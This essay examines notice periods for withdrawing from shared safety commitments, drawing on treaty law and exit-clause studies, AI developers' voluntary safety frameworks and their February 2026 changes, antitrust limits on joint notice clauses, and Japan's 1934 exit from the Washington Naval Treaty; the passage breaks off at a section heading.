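# Mandatory notice periods before withdrawal from shared safety commitments

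## What a notice period is and how it is designed

A notice period is the time that must pass between a party's formal announcement that it is leaving an agreement and the day the agreement stops binding it. Until that day, the party keeps all its obligations under the agreement. For example, the United States notified the United Nations on 4 November 2019 that it was leaving the Paris Agreement, the climate treaty of 2015, but it remained a party until 4 November 2020.

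President Trump had announced the decision much earlier, on 1 June 2017 (Huikuri and Shim 2024, *Never Let Me Go*, a study of exit clauses), but a speech does not start the notice period. The agreement had entered into force on 4 November 2016, and no party could give notice for the first three years, which is called a lock-in period. (Some of the legal literature calls it a "waiting period", which is confusing because the notice period is also a wait.) The notice period is added to the lock-in period, so a government that decided to leave on the day the agreement entered into force would still have had to wait four years.

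A shared safety commitment is a promise by several states or companies to refrain from something dangerous or to pool their efforts against a danger. Examples include a limit on missile defences, a ban on landmines, a common fund against epidemics, or a pledge by AI developers not to build certain systems. The effect of a notice period depends on whether the parties are partners or competitors. Partners benefit from pooling effort, money or rules, so each loses when another leaves. If a large donor to a health fund gives twelve months' notice, the other members have a year to find the money. Competitors each restrain themselves only because the other does, and may gain an advantage by stopping first. Twelve months' notice of withdrawal from an arms limit gives the remaining parties a year to get ready, but the departing rival has the same year and began planning earlier.

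How useful a year's notice is to competitors depends on their response time, which is how long they need to protect themselves once they know another party is leaving. It also depends on preparation, which is the work towards the restricted activity that the leaver may lawfully do while still bound. Competitors fear breakout, in which one of them starts the restricted activity, openly or in secret, to gain an advantage before the others can respond.

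A party can also stop performing its obligations without leaving. A state may lawfully suspend performance where another party has materially violated the treaty, and it can avoid a notice period this way because it remains a member. A state can also cheat, so a notice rule applies only to those that prefer to leave lawfully. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, distinguishes exit from breach because exit is public, formal and lawful, but he concedes that one might wonder why a government would choose exit when private cheating is available and hard to detect.

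### What the delay is for

Writers on treaty exit describe several purposes for the delay, which do not all serve the same party. One is to let the withdrawing party reconsider. A state may take back its notice before it takes effect (revocation), and a longer period gives a court, a parliament or a new government more chance to intervene. South Africa gave notice on 19 October 2016 that it was leaving the International Criminal Court and revoked the notice on 7 March 2017 (Helfer 2019, *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*). It is hard to tell from the standard figures how often this happens, because Helfer's 2005 count of 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004 left out every notice that a state took back in time.

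The delay also gives the other parties time to bargain with the leaver or adjust to its absence. Under Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union, a departing member and the Union have up to two years, with a possible extension, to settle the terms of departure. Sometimes a party gives notice mainly in order to bargain. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, interprets the American departures from the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s as examples. In his account, the organisations stood to lose American money and support, and the United States rejoined after pressing their members to change course. Such pressure works among partners, who have something to lose, but competitors may just as well respond to a notice by starting to arm.

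The most important purpose of a notice period in safety commitments is to prevent sudden opportunism. All parties, including the one leaving, remain bound during the period, and a state remains responsible after it leaves for breaches it committed before its exit took effect. Helfer argues that these rules discourage a state from quitting and then immediately doing what it had promised not to do. The argument is legally sound, but the rules work in practice only if warning the other parties removes the advantage of moving first, which requires that they can do something useful with the warning.

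Exit clauses should also make states readier to join, though the right to leave and the delay have opposing effects. The right to leave protects a state if the agreement turns out badly, so more states sign and they may accept deeper commitments. But a state that expects its partners to quit soon has less reason to spend money on complying now, and the delay is meant to reduce that fear. Helfer describes the trade-off for negotiators. Governments will leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes burdensome if exit is easy, but if exit is difficult they may refuse to sign, or sign and then break the rules when compliance becomes unexpectedly burdensome.

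### The default rules of treaty law

A treaty's own exit clause governs withdrawal. If the treaty has no such clause, the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 27 January 1980, applies. Under Article 56, a party may then withdraw only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. It must also give at least twelve months' notice.

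"The nature of the treaty" is a vague test, and the drafters disagreed about it. Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, reporting to the UN's International Law Commission in 1957, wanted to presume that a treaty with no withdrawal terms could end only if all parties agreed, with exceptions for treaties such as alliances and commercial agreements. In a 1963 report, Sir Humphrey Waldock instead proposed that states could leave trade treaties, alliances, agreements on technical cooperation and most international organisations, but not boundary settlements, peace treaties or disarmament treaties. His lists roughly match the distinction between partners and competitors, since they allowed exit from many agreements in which states pool their efforts but not from those in which rivals disarm. His scheme divided the Commission, and Article 56 is the resulting compromise.

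Helfer notes that some states have withdrawn without giving the year's notice, including the United States, which gave no notice period when it left an optional protocol on consular disputes. He also regards it as an open question whether these rules are customary law, which would bind states that never joined the Convention.

Article 65 applies when a state relies on a ground for leaving that the Convention itself supplies, such as another party's serious breach or a fundamental change of circumstances. The state must notify the other parties and give them at least three months to object, except in cases of special urgency. It may go ahead if nobody objects, but if any party does, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. On paper, the same procedure applies to suspension. A government that wants to leave because its rival is cheating therefore faces a shorter minimum delay than one that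 has merely changed its mind, although a single objection can delay it further.

The Convention applies only to treaties between states, so it gives companies that sign a joint pledge no default notice period. If they want one, they have to write it into the pledge.

### What the drafters of a clause decide

Notice periods range in length from zero (a member may leave the International Monetary Fund at any time) to the two years of Article 50. An agreement may also have a lock-in, an initial term that must pass before a party can leave. Huikuri and Shim found initial terms from five years to several decades in bilateral investment treaties, by which two states protect each other's investors. Some of these treaties allow termination only during a fixed window, and a government that misses it is bound for another term. To compare such clauses, they calculate an "effective commitment period",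 the number of years a treaty would stay in force if a state gave notice the day after ratifying it. This measure is useful for any agreement, since a short notice period after a long lock-in can hold a party for longer than a year's notice alone.

Most withdrawal clauses don't require a party to give reasons. The usual notice is a letter of two or three paragraphs to the depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's records. Arms control is the main exception. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, allowed a party to withdraw only if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, and the party had to name those events in its notice. Because the withdrawing party alone judges whether this condition is met, the condition cannot stop a determined government,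 but it does require a written reason, which the other side can examine and perhaps address. Drafters also decide who receives the notice. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, it goes to all the other parties and to the UN Security Council, which has powers that the parties lack.

Under Article 68 of the Vienna Convention, a state may by default revoke its notice of withdrawal at any time before it takes effect. Partners will usually welcome that. Between competitors, free revocation has a drawback, because a state could give notice, see how its rivals react, revoke on the last day and then give notice again, staying permanently close to withdrawal.

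A state that has given notice remains bound by the treaty until its withdrawal takes effect, so the scope of the treaty's ban determines how far the state can prepare in the meantime. Helfer lists several ways in which notice provisions vary, including the length of notice, its recipients and whether a state may revoke it, but does not list preparation. The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 covers the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines, so a departing state cannot lawfully build up a stock during the notice period. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members to make nuclear weapons but allows them to enrich uranium for civilian purposes under inspection, which is much of the work towards a bomb. A notice period under the landmine ban therefore restricts preparation more than one of the same length under the nuclear treaty.

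Some treaties delay withdrawal for longer in wartime, when states are likely to be most tempted to leave. The Geneva Conventions of 1949, on the treatment of the wounded, prisoners and civilians, have a one-year notice period, but a notice given by a state at war does not take effect until peace has been made and protected persons have been released and repatriated. The Mine Ban Convention has a similar rule for a state that is in an armed conflict when its notice period ends.

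Some duties may also continue after a party withdraws. Investment treaties commonly protect existing investments for another ten, fifteen or twenty years. The Energy Charter Treaty, which covers investment in energy, protects them for twenty. Such an extension suits debts and investments already made, but between rivals it would amount to a longer notice period.

Finally, drafters decide whether one exit ends the agreement for everyone. A bilateral treaty ends for both sides on the same day. A multilateral one normally continues among the remaining parties unless its text provides otherwise. The 1952 Convention on the Political Rights of Women, for example, would lapse if withdrawals left it with fewer than six parties. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battle fleets of five powers, notice by one power ended the treaty for all. The difference is large among competitors,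 because lawful withdrawal is not a breach, and if the agreement continues, the remaining parties may not stop complying in response. Any that also want to leave must give notice and serve the full period themselves, so a party that takes two months to decide stays bound two months longer than the first to leave.

| Agreement | Lock-in | Notice | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | In force at least to the end of 1936 | Two years | One notice ends it for all |
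| International Monetary Fund, Articles of Agreement (1944) | None | None | Effective on receipt |
| Geneva Conventions (1949) | None | One year | No exit during a war |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | None | Three months | Supreme interests; notice also to the Security Council |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | None | Six months | Supreme interests; ends for both sides |
| Energy Charter Treaty (1994) | Five years | One year | Existing investments protected for 20 more years |
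| Mine Ban Convention (1997) | None | Six months | Full explanation; no exit during an armed conflict |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) and Paris Agreement (2015) | Three years | One year | No reasons required |
| Treaty on European Union, Article 50 | None | Up to two years, extendable | Sooner if the exit terms are agreed |

### Patterns across many treaties

Political scientists have asked whether the length of notice depends on the problem an agreement is meant to solve. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) uses a random sample of 142 agreements from the UN's treaty series. Helfer reports that 60 per cent of these had an exit clause, which is consistent with the figure of 86 agreements that others give for the study. Human rights agreements almost always had one, while more than half of the security agreements did not. According to Helfer, the most common notice periods are twelve and six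 months. Most of the sampled treaties were bilateral, so they provide limited evidence about large multilateral agreements.

Koremenos and Nau distinguish enforcement problems from commitment problems. In an enforcement problem, each party has an incentive to defect while the others comply, as when a state fishes beyond its quota. In a commitment problem, a government may later want to break a promise that was valuable only because it would last, as when it welcomes a foreign factory and then seizes it. Agreements with enforcement problems tend to have longer notice periods, and agreements with commitment problems tend to have longer lock-ins. Helfer reports the same result from Koremenos (2016), which also uses a random sample of treaties. The pattern makes sense because notice shortens the time a defector can profit while the others still comply, whereas a lock-in covers the years after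 investing, when an investor is most exposed.

For safety commitments, "enforcement problem" is too broad a category, because it covers both partners free-riding on a climate treaty and competitors in an arms race. Some of the best-known arms treaties also don't fit the pattern well. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty set shorter notice periods than Kyoto and Paris, although their parties had strong reasons to fear defection. A likely explanation is that a notice period binds both sides. A state that distrusts its rival wants the rival to be bound but wants to be free to respond quickly itself, and one clause cannot provide both.

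Huikuri and Shim found a version of this dilemma in 2,536 investment treaties. Capital-exporting states want to bind the governments that host their firms, but the same exit clause applies to them. The effective commitment period was longer the less democratic the partner was when the exporter was a democracy, but they detected no such effect when the exporter was an autocracy. Meyer's *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (2010) treats exit costs as something states bargain over, with concessions to a state whose power is growing. Notice periods may therefore reflect which party needed the agreement more, as well as how much warning the parties required.

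A long notice period does not necessarily deter states from joining an agreement. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) covers 619 environmental agreements with three or more parties, signed between 1994 and 2014. About 36 per cent had no notice period, about 34 per cent had one of exactly twelve months, and just over a quarter had a shorter one. Only around 2 per cent, roughly a dozen agreements, had more than twelve months. The paper models which states signed which agreements between 2004 and 2014, allowing for the effect of each state's decision on others. The odds of signing were over ten times higher for agreements with more than twelve months' notice than for those with exactly twelve in the main model, and 7.6 times higher in an alternative version. Shorter periods were associated with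 lower odds. States also favoured notice lengths they had accepted before, and having signed four agreements with a given length instead of one roughly doubled the odds that a state would sign another.

About a dozen treaties are weak evidence for tenfold odds. When Peacock and colleagues ran the same model on data for 1994 to 2004, the result reversed, and long notice was associated with fewer signatures. They infer that the effect changed over time, but a few unusually popular or unpopular treaties could equally explain the figures in each decade.

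Even a stable correlation would not establish the cause. Negotiators settle the notice period along with the rest of the text, and a government that helped write a treaty it wants will probably sign it whatever the exit clause says. Peacock and colleagues tried to allow for this by looking separately at states that joined after a treaty was in force, and report results in line with their expectations. But no dataset includes the agreements that collapsed in negotiation because nobody would accept the clause. A signature also doesn't show whether a state stayed longer than it otherwise would have, or whether the others used the warning when it left. Peacock and colleagues observe that states do not always fulfil their obligations even before they formally withdraw. Competitors most need the delay to work when one member's exit would threaten another's security, which is seldom the case in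 environmental agreements, despite their free-riding.

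## AI companies' safety commitments, which can change without notice

The companies that build the most capable AI systems are the kind of competitors that most need a delay before exit. In a July 2026 statement quoted in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), senior employees of several of these companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Yet the companies' joint safety commitments set no notice period and would score zero on the "effective commitment period" that Huikuri and Shim calculate for investment treaties.

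### What the joint pledges provide

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. A framework sets thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable, and describes what the company will do if a model reaches them.

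The policy archive AGORA reproduces the text of the commitments in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text has no terms on withdrawal, notice or duration. Its only provisions on change are that the companies' approaches "may evolve" and that a company that changes its approach will explain why through public updates. The text sets no deadline for these updates, so a company may publish one before, on the day of, or after the change.

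The document's strongest promise is that a company will not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risk below its thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, and the wording about evolving approaches expressly covers the paragraph containing this promise. A company that found the promise inconvenient could raise a threshold or rewrite its framework, publish its reasons, and still claim to be keeping the Seoul commitments. No treaty in the previous section lets one party rewrite its own obligations this way, and a company that can do so has little need to withdraw.

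A signatory can also fail to carry out its commitments without having to announce that it is leaving. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares companies' published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By December 2025, ten months after the French summit, four more companies had joined the Seoul commitments, bringing the total to twenty, but METR counted only twelve companies with a published framework. IBM, Mistral AI and Samsung Electronics had signed in Seoul but are not among the twelve.

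In July 2023 a first group of AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration, which they intended to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, according to the text in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that after Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, reporters asked sixteen signatories whether they would keep their promises, and only a handful would answer publicly. Inflection AI confirmed that its commitments remained in place, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Under a treaty with a withdrawal clause, reporters would not have needed to ask, because a party that has not given notice is still bound.

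The most recent joint pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. The companies agreed to four layers of control: internal monitoring of their models, a team to check that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), but it has no legal force. No term on withdrawal appears in the long passages in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) or in the summary in law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The signatories declared, however,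 that they were committed to the controls whether or not the law required them.

The accord now has some deadlines. Officials met the six companies on 3 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing the internal controls, as The Standard reports from a White House statement. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They will also "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance, which is a weaker commitment. Outsiders can use these deadlines to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but the deadlines don't settle what a company must do, or whom it must tell, if it later dismisses the auditor.

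Some large developers are outside the accord. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. A notice term among the six signatories would have given no warning of those two companies' plans.

### Anthropic's change of February 2026

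The joint pledges leave the details to each company, so a developer's most restrictive promises are in its own framework. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Version 2.2, which applied until February 2026, listed dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each would require. One was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. METR listed Anthropic among eight developers that had committed to halt development if a dangerous capability arrived before the safeguards for it.

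Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, and it took effect the same day. The company dropped its general pledge to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic instead undertook to publish Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its safety goals, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. It also separated the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should adopt.

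Anthropic's own rules allowed same-day notice. Under version 2.2, the company had to update the public text before a change took effect and record the differences in a changelog, but there was no minimum interval between the update and the change. The board also had to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic created to hold it to its public mission. These steps could slow a decision inside the company, but they gave people outside it no time to respond.

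Anthropic mainly argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that he did not think Anthropic would help anyone by stopping training models while its competitors went ahead. The company also argued that tests of dangerous capabilities had been less conclusive than it had hoped, that governments had been slow to regulate, and that one company might not be able to achieve the strongest safeguards alone.

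Chris Painter, METR's policy director, had read a draft and told *Time* that he welcomed the emphasis on public risk reports but worried that, without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. He also took the change as evidence that methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models' capabilities. A more general criticism is that a pledge to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, so a company that drops the pledge because competitors are close has removed it in the situation it was written for.

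Anthropic's argument describes the incentives well, since a lone pause does not restrain anyone else. That was equally true in 2023, when the company made the promise without requiring its rivals to make the same one. The argument is a reason to doubt unilateral pledges in general, but it does not explain why this one had to end on the day of the announcement. If no model was about to trigger the old rule, Anthropic could have kept it for a few more months with little disadvantage.

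The replacement is also harder for others to monitor. Anthropic judges whether it has a "significant lead" from what it knows about its own unreleased models and what it guesses about everyone else's. A state that invokes a supreme-interests clause also judges for itself whether the clause applies, but it must give its reasons and wait before withdrawing. Under version 3.0, a competitor's progress could free Anthropic from having to pause without any further announcement of a policy change.

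### Safeguards that depend on a rival's conduct

OpenAI had already made some of its commitments conditional on what other developers do. The second version of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, requires sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model with "High" capabilities, which significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. A model with "Critical" capabilities, which create new kinds of risk of severe harm, also needs them during development.

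The framework lets OpenAI lower these requirements if another developer produces or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The rationale is based on marginal risk, since withholding a dangerous capability prevents less harm once it is available elsewhere.

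This provision resembles the right to suspend a treaty after another party's material breach, except that the other developer need not have promised anything. A company that never signed the Seoul commitments could trigger it. OpenAI's trigger is more visible than the test in Anthropic's version 3.0, at least when the rival system is public, and OpenAI also sets a minimum level for safeguards. However, that minimum is not fixed, and if several developers adopted the same rule, each could lower its safeguards to slightly above those of the least careful one.

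Such conditions were common before 2026. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. It promised in that case to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. None of the three companies set a waiting period, presumably because each wanted to be able to respond to a rival immediately.

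### Notice before a change and disclosure after it

The public acknowledgement OpenAI promises is valuable, but it can come after a change has taken effect, in which case the company has disclosed the change without giving advance notice. Current laws and codes on safety frameworks mostly require disclosure.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. This makes a company's own promises legally binding, unlike the Seoul commitments, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. But the company can still change its framework, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. On a plain reading, it could follow the new rules for most of a month while the old ones remained on its website.

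The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy of any updated framework within five business days of confirming it. They must also keep a changelog of how and why the framework changed. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based largely on the code, adds an assessment of the framework at least once a year. Meta declined to sign the code, so the five-day deadline does not cover every large developer.

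The table applies each rule to a change that a company confirmed and put into effect on 24 February 2026. The dates in the table are calculated, and the last row shows a hypothetical rule that no company has adopted.

| Rule | Who must learn of the change | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | The public | None set |
| Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 | The public | 24 February 2026, before the change takes effect |
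| EU code of practice | The AI Office | 3 March 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | The public | 26 March 2026 |
| Hypothetical 90-day notice | The public | 26 November 2025 |

Executives who know they must publish a justification may still avoid changes they would be embarrassed to explain. Disclosure also lets customers, employees and legislators respond afterwards, but by then the company has already begun to act under the new rule, and persuading it to go back is harder than persuading it to wait. Nor does disclosure prevent sudden opportunism, since a developer could drop a safeguard and release a model the same afternoon and still meet both deadlines.

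### The antitrust problem

Competition law is an obstacle to notice periods between rival companies, but not between rival states. In the United States, it forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that agree to slow product development together, rather than each deciding alone, may have formed a cartel. If they also promised to warn each other before speeding up again, they would be sharing their future plans, and a court could treat the promise as part of an illegal agreement or as evidence of one.

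Four subscribers to AI services made this accusation on 18 September 2026, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in a federal court in California. They hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Six days before the suit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for the industry to coordinate on slowing AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. The plaintiffs argue that the companies thereby agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have required, and that this made the subscriptions worth less. Huamani reports that they object to "collective restraint", not to a company slowing down on its own.

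Amodei had anticipated this difficulty in the essay, where he asked the American government to mediate discussions between the companies, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver" allowing certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work. The two positions are partly compatible, since a company can admit outside evaluators on its own but needs an agreement with the others to set a joint rule on when each may relax its safeguards.

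The court has not decided whether the companies agreed to anything unlawful. In October, the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempts to separate the claims against it from the rest and to invoke arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November, the judge refused to separate the claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). For now, the case mainly shows lawyers who advise AI companies that even publicly supporting a rival's proposal carries some risk. Crowell & Moring raise a similar concern about the White House Accord, whose signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

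American courts have considered advance notice between rivals in a dispute over petrol additives. Ethyl, Du Pont and two smaller companies made all the lead-based compounds that American refiners added to petrol to stop engines knocking. Their contracts generally promised customers 30 days' notice of a price increase. The companies often announced increases a few days before that deadline, which gave the others time to announce the same increase for the same date. The Federal Trade Commission decided in 1983 that this and other pricing practices were unfair methods of competition, although it had not proved that the companies had agreed on them.

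A federal appeals court overturned the decision in 1984 in *du Pont v. FTC*, usually called the Ethyl case. Where the companies had no agreement with each other, the court required evidence that they had an anticompetitive purpose or lacked an independent, legitimate business reason for their conduct. The companies had such a reason for giving notice, because buyers wanted time to plan for higher prices. Ethyl had also begun giving notice when it was the only producer and had no competitor to signal to.

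The ruling protects an AI company that decides alone to give its customers or the public ninety days' warning of a change to its safety framework. It offers much less protection to a joint notice clause, which is an agreement between developers, because the additive makers won largely on the ground that nobody had proved an agreement. A safety purpose might not make the clause lawful either. In 1978 an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court held that such an argument could not justify a restraint on competition. A court might still distinguish a duty to warn from a duty to slow down, since a company that has given notice can change its policy when the period ends. But a ninety-day notice clause obliges each company to keep its old restraints for ninety days, and the plaintiffs in California would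 presumably argue that this is a short agreement to slow down.

Revocable notices also create a difficulty for companies, because the back and forth they allow between states can look like negotiation when companies do it. In 1992 the Justice Department sued eight airlines and the company that published their fares. It alleged that the airlines announced fare increases, watched how competitors responded, and then withdrew or changed the increases until everyone had settled on the same one. The airlines accepted limits on such announcements to end the case.

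One reply is that the law could require each company separately to notify a regulator or the public. No company would then be promising anything to a competitor, and the legal duty would give each an independent reason to give notice. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not oppose the companies asking Congress, the White House or government agencies for regulation. American law generally protects even joint lobbying of this sort. The European code already has a suitable recipient in the AI Office, and legislators could move the code's deadline from five business days after a change to some weeks before it.

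This avoids only part of the problem. A public notice also reaches competitors, and the alleged conspiracy in the California case consists largely of public statements. A confidential notice to a regulator would reduce that risk, but rivals would learn nothing, and any protection would depend on what the regulator did with the warning. Government encouragement without a legal duty would not remove the risk either, because American courts have long held that officials' approval does not by itself exempt an agreement from antitrust law. The President's signature on the White House Accord would therefore not make a notice clause in it safe from antitrust liability.

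### A hypothetical: ninety days' notice of the February change

Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its safety framework on 24 February 2026. If the law had required every large developer to give ninety days' public notice before weakening its framework, Anthropic's old pledge to pause would have continued to bind it until 25 May.

Anthropic could have used those months to prepare. A promise to halt development at a dangerous threshold does not prevent a company from buying chips, collecting data or improving models that are still below the threshold. The old pledge would have restricted Anthropic only if one of its models had crossed a threshold before 25 May without the required safeguards, and then only for the rest of the period.

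OpenAI could not have used its adjustment provision in response to the notice alone, because the provision applies only when another developer has produced or released a system. It could have announced its own plan to relax its framework. If it had taken a week to decide, the same ninety-day rule would have bound it until 1 June, a week longer than Anthropic. It could instead have declared that it would keep its conditions for halting development, and tried to attract customers and staff who cared about the difference. Google DeepMind would have had much the same choice, as would Meta, which had promised to stop developing any model that reached its critical risk threshold if it could not reduce the danger.

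The notice would have mattered less to xAI and Amazon. METR found no commitment to halt development in either company's framework, so neither company had such a promise to relax. Both would have learned that Anthropic was less likely to pause after May, which, if anything, was a reason to hurry.

These responses concern the companies' market positions and do not protect anyone from a dangerous model. A state that learns its rival is leaving an arms limit can strengthen its own defences, but an AI company has few comparable measures beyond securing its own computers. Governments would have been best placed to use the warning, because they could have questioned Anthropic, tested its models or begun work on rules to replace the pledge. A legislature can hold a hearing within ninety days, but it usually needs longer to pass a statute.

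The notice period would have been most useful for answering Anthropic's argument that pausing alone was futile. The natural response was for the other companies to offer to pause under the same conditions, after which Anthropic could have revoked its notice. Without a waiver, though, the companies would have risked an antitrust suit by negotiating such an agreement. A regulator that received the notice could have asked each company separately whether it would pause on those terms.

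Somebody would also have had to decide whether version 3.0 weakened the framework. Anthropic dropped the pause pledge but added regular risk reports, and could have argued that the new policy was stronger overall. California avoids this question by covering every material modification, whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. That works for disclosure, but a ninety-day wait for every material change would also delay new safeguards. A notice rule would therefore have to treat each provision separately, so that a company could tighten one immediately while it waited to loosen another.

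## Two arms limits between rivals, one with two years' notice and one with none

Rival states have left arms limits with far more than ninety days' notice and with almost none. In December 1934, Japan gave two years' notice that it was ending the Washington Naval Treaty. In August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear tests and exploded a bomb less than two days later.

### Japan's exit from the Washington Naval Treaty

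The treaty of February 1922 mainly limited capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that navies then considered decisive. It set long-run ceilings of 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy, according to the text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). A new capital ship could displace no more than 35,000 tons and carry no gun above 16 inches in calibre. The powers could build new ones only to replace old ones, on a fixed timetable. In 1930 they signed a second treaty in London, which postponed nearly all of those replacements until after 1936, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

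Article XXIII of the Washington treaty kept it in force until at least 31 December 1936. To end it on that day, a power had to give notice two years earlier. A later notice would end the treaty two years after the American government received it. One power's notice ended the treaty for all five, and they had to meet in conference within a year of the notice. That left them at least another year under the old limits to act on whatever the conference decided.

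The two-year notice requirement protected the parties only in peacetime. Under Article XXII, a power at war could suspend most of its obligations as soon as it had notified the others, if it judged that the war affected its naval defence.

Japan's ambassador in Washington, Hirosi Saito, delivered the notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936. In the accompanying note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, he explained that his government wanted to abolish the ratios between the fleets. It had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, and all had refused. He added that Japan had "no intention whatever to proceed to naval aggrandisement". The American Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, pointed out in a *Press Release Issued by the Department of State* (1934) that the treaty still applied and that governments had two years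 to consider what would follow it. *Time* magazine remarked that the whole world had long expected the notice, and British, American and Japanese delegates had been arguing over the ratios in London since October.

The Japanese navy was already designing new battleships. According to Navypedia, a reference site on warships, its designers prepared 24 studies in 1934 and 1935, with displacements from 49,000 to 68,000 tonnes. They expected the locks of the Panama Canal to restrict the size of American battleships, and no such limit applied to Japan's. By October 1935 they had settled the main features of the ship that became the *Yamato*, including nine 460-millimetre (about 18-inch) guns.

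This work was lawful because the treaty restricted the building and arming of ships and did not mention design. It is less clear whether the gun tests were lawful. Two weeks before the treaty expired, the American ambassador in Tokyo, Joseph Grew, passed on British information that Japan was testing 16-inch and 18-inch guns (*The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, 1936). The British naval attaché thought Japan was probably using specially built monitors, small ships that carry heavy guns. If he was right, the 18-inch tests broke the treaty, though tests on land would not have.

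From the notice, the other powers knew when the limits would end but not what ships Japan planned. Under the Washington treaty, each power had to tell the others the dates, displacement and main dimensions of any replacement ship, but that duty lapsed with the rest of the treaty. Grew reported that Japan's navy minister had told politicians on 15 December 1936 that the navy would keep its construction plans secret. Foreign naval attachés in Tokyo guessed that Japan would build battleships of up to 50,000 tons with guns of 16 inches or more. They were right that the ships would be very large, but Japan hid the calibre by calling the guns a "special type 40 cm". According to NavWeaps, American analysts did not identify the guns correctly until February 1944.

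### How Britain and the United States used the two years

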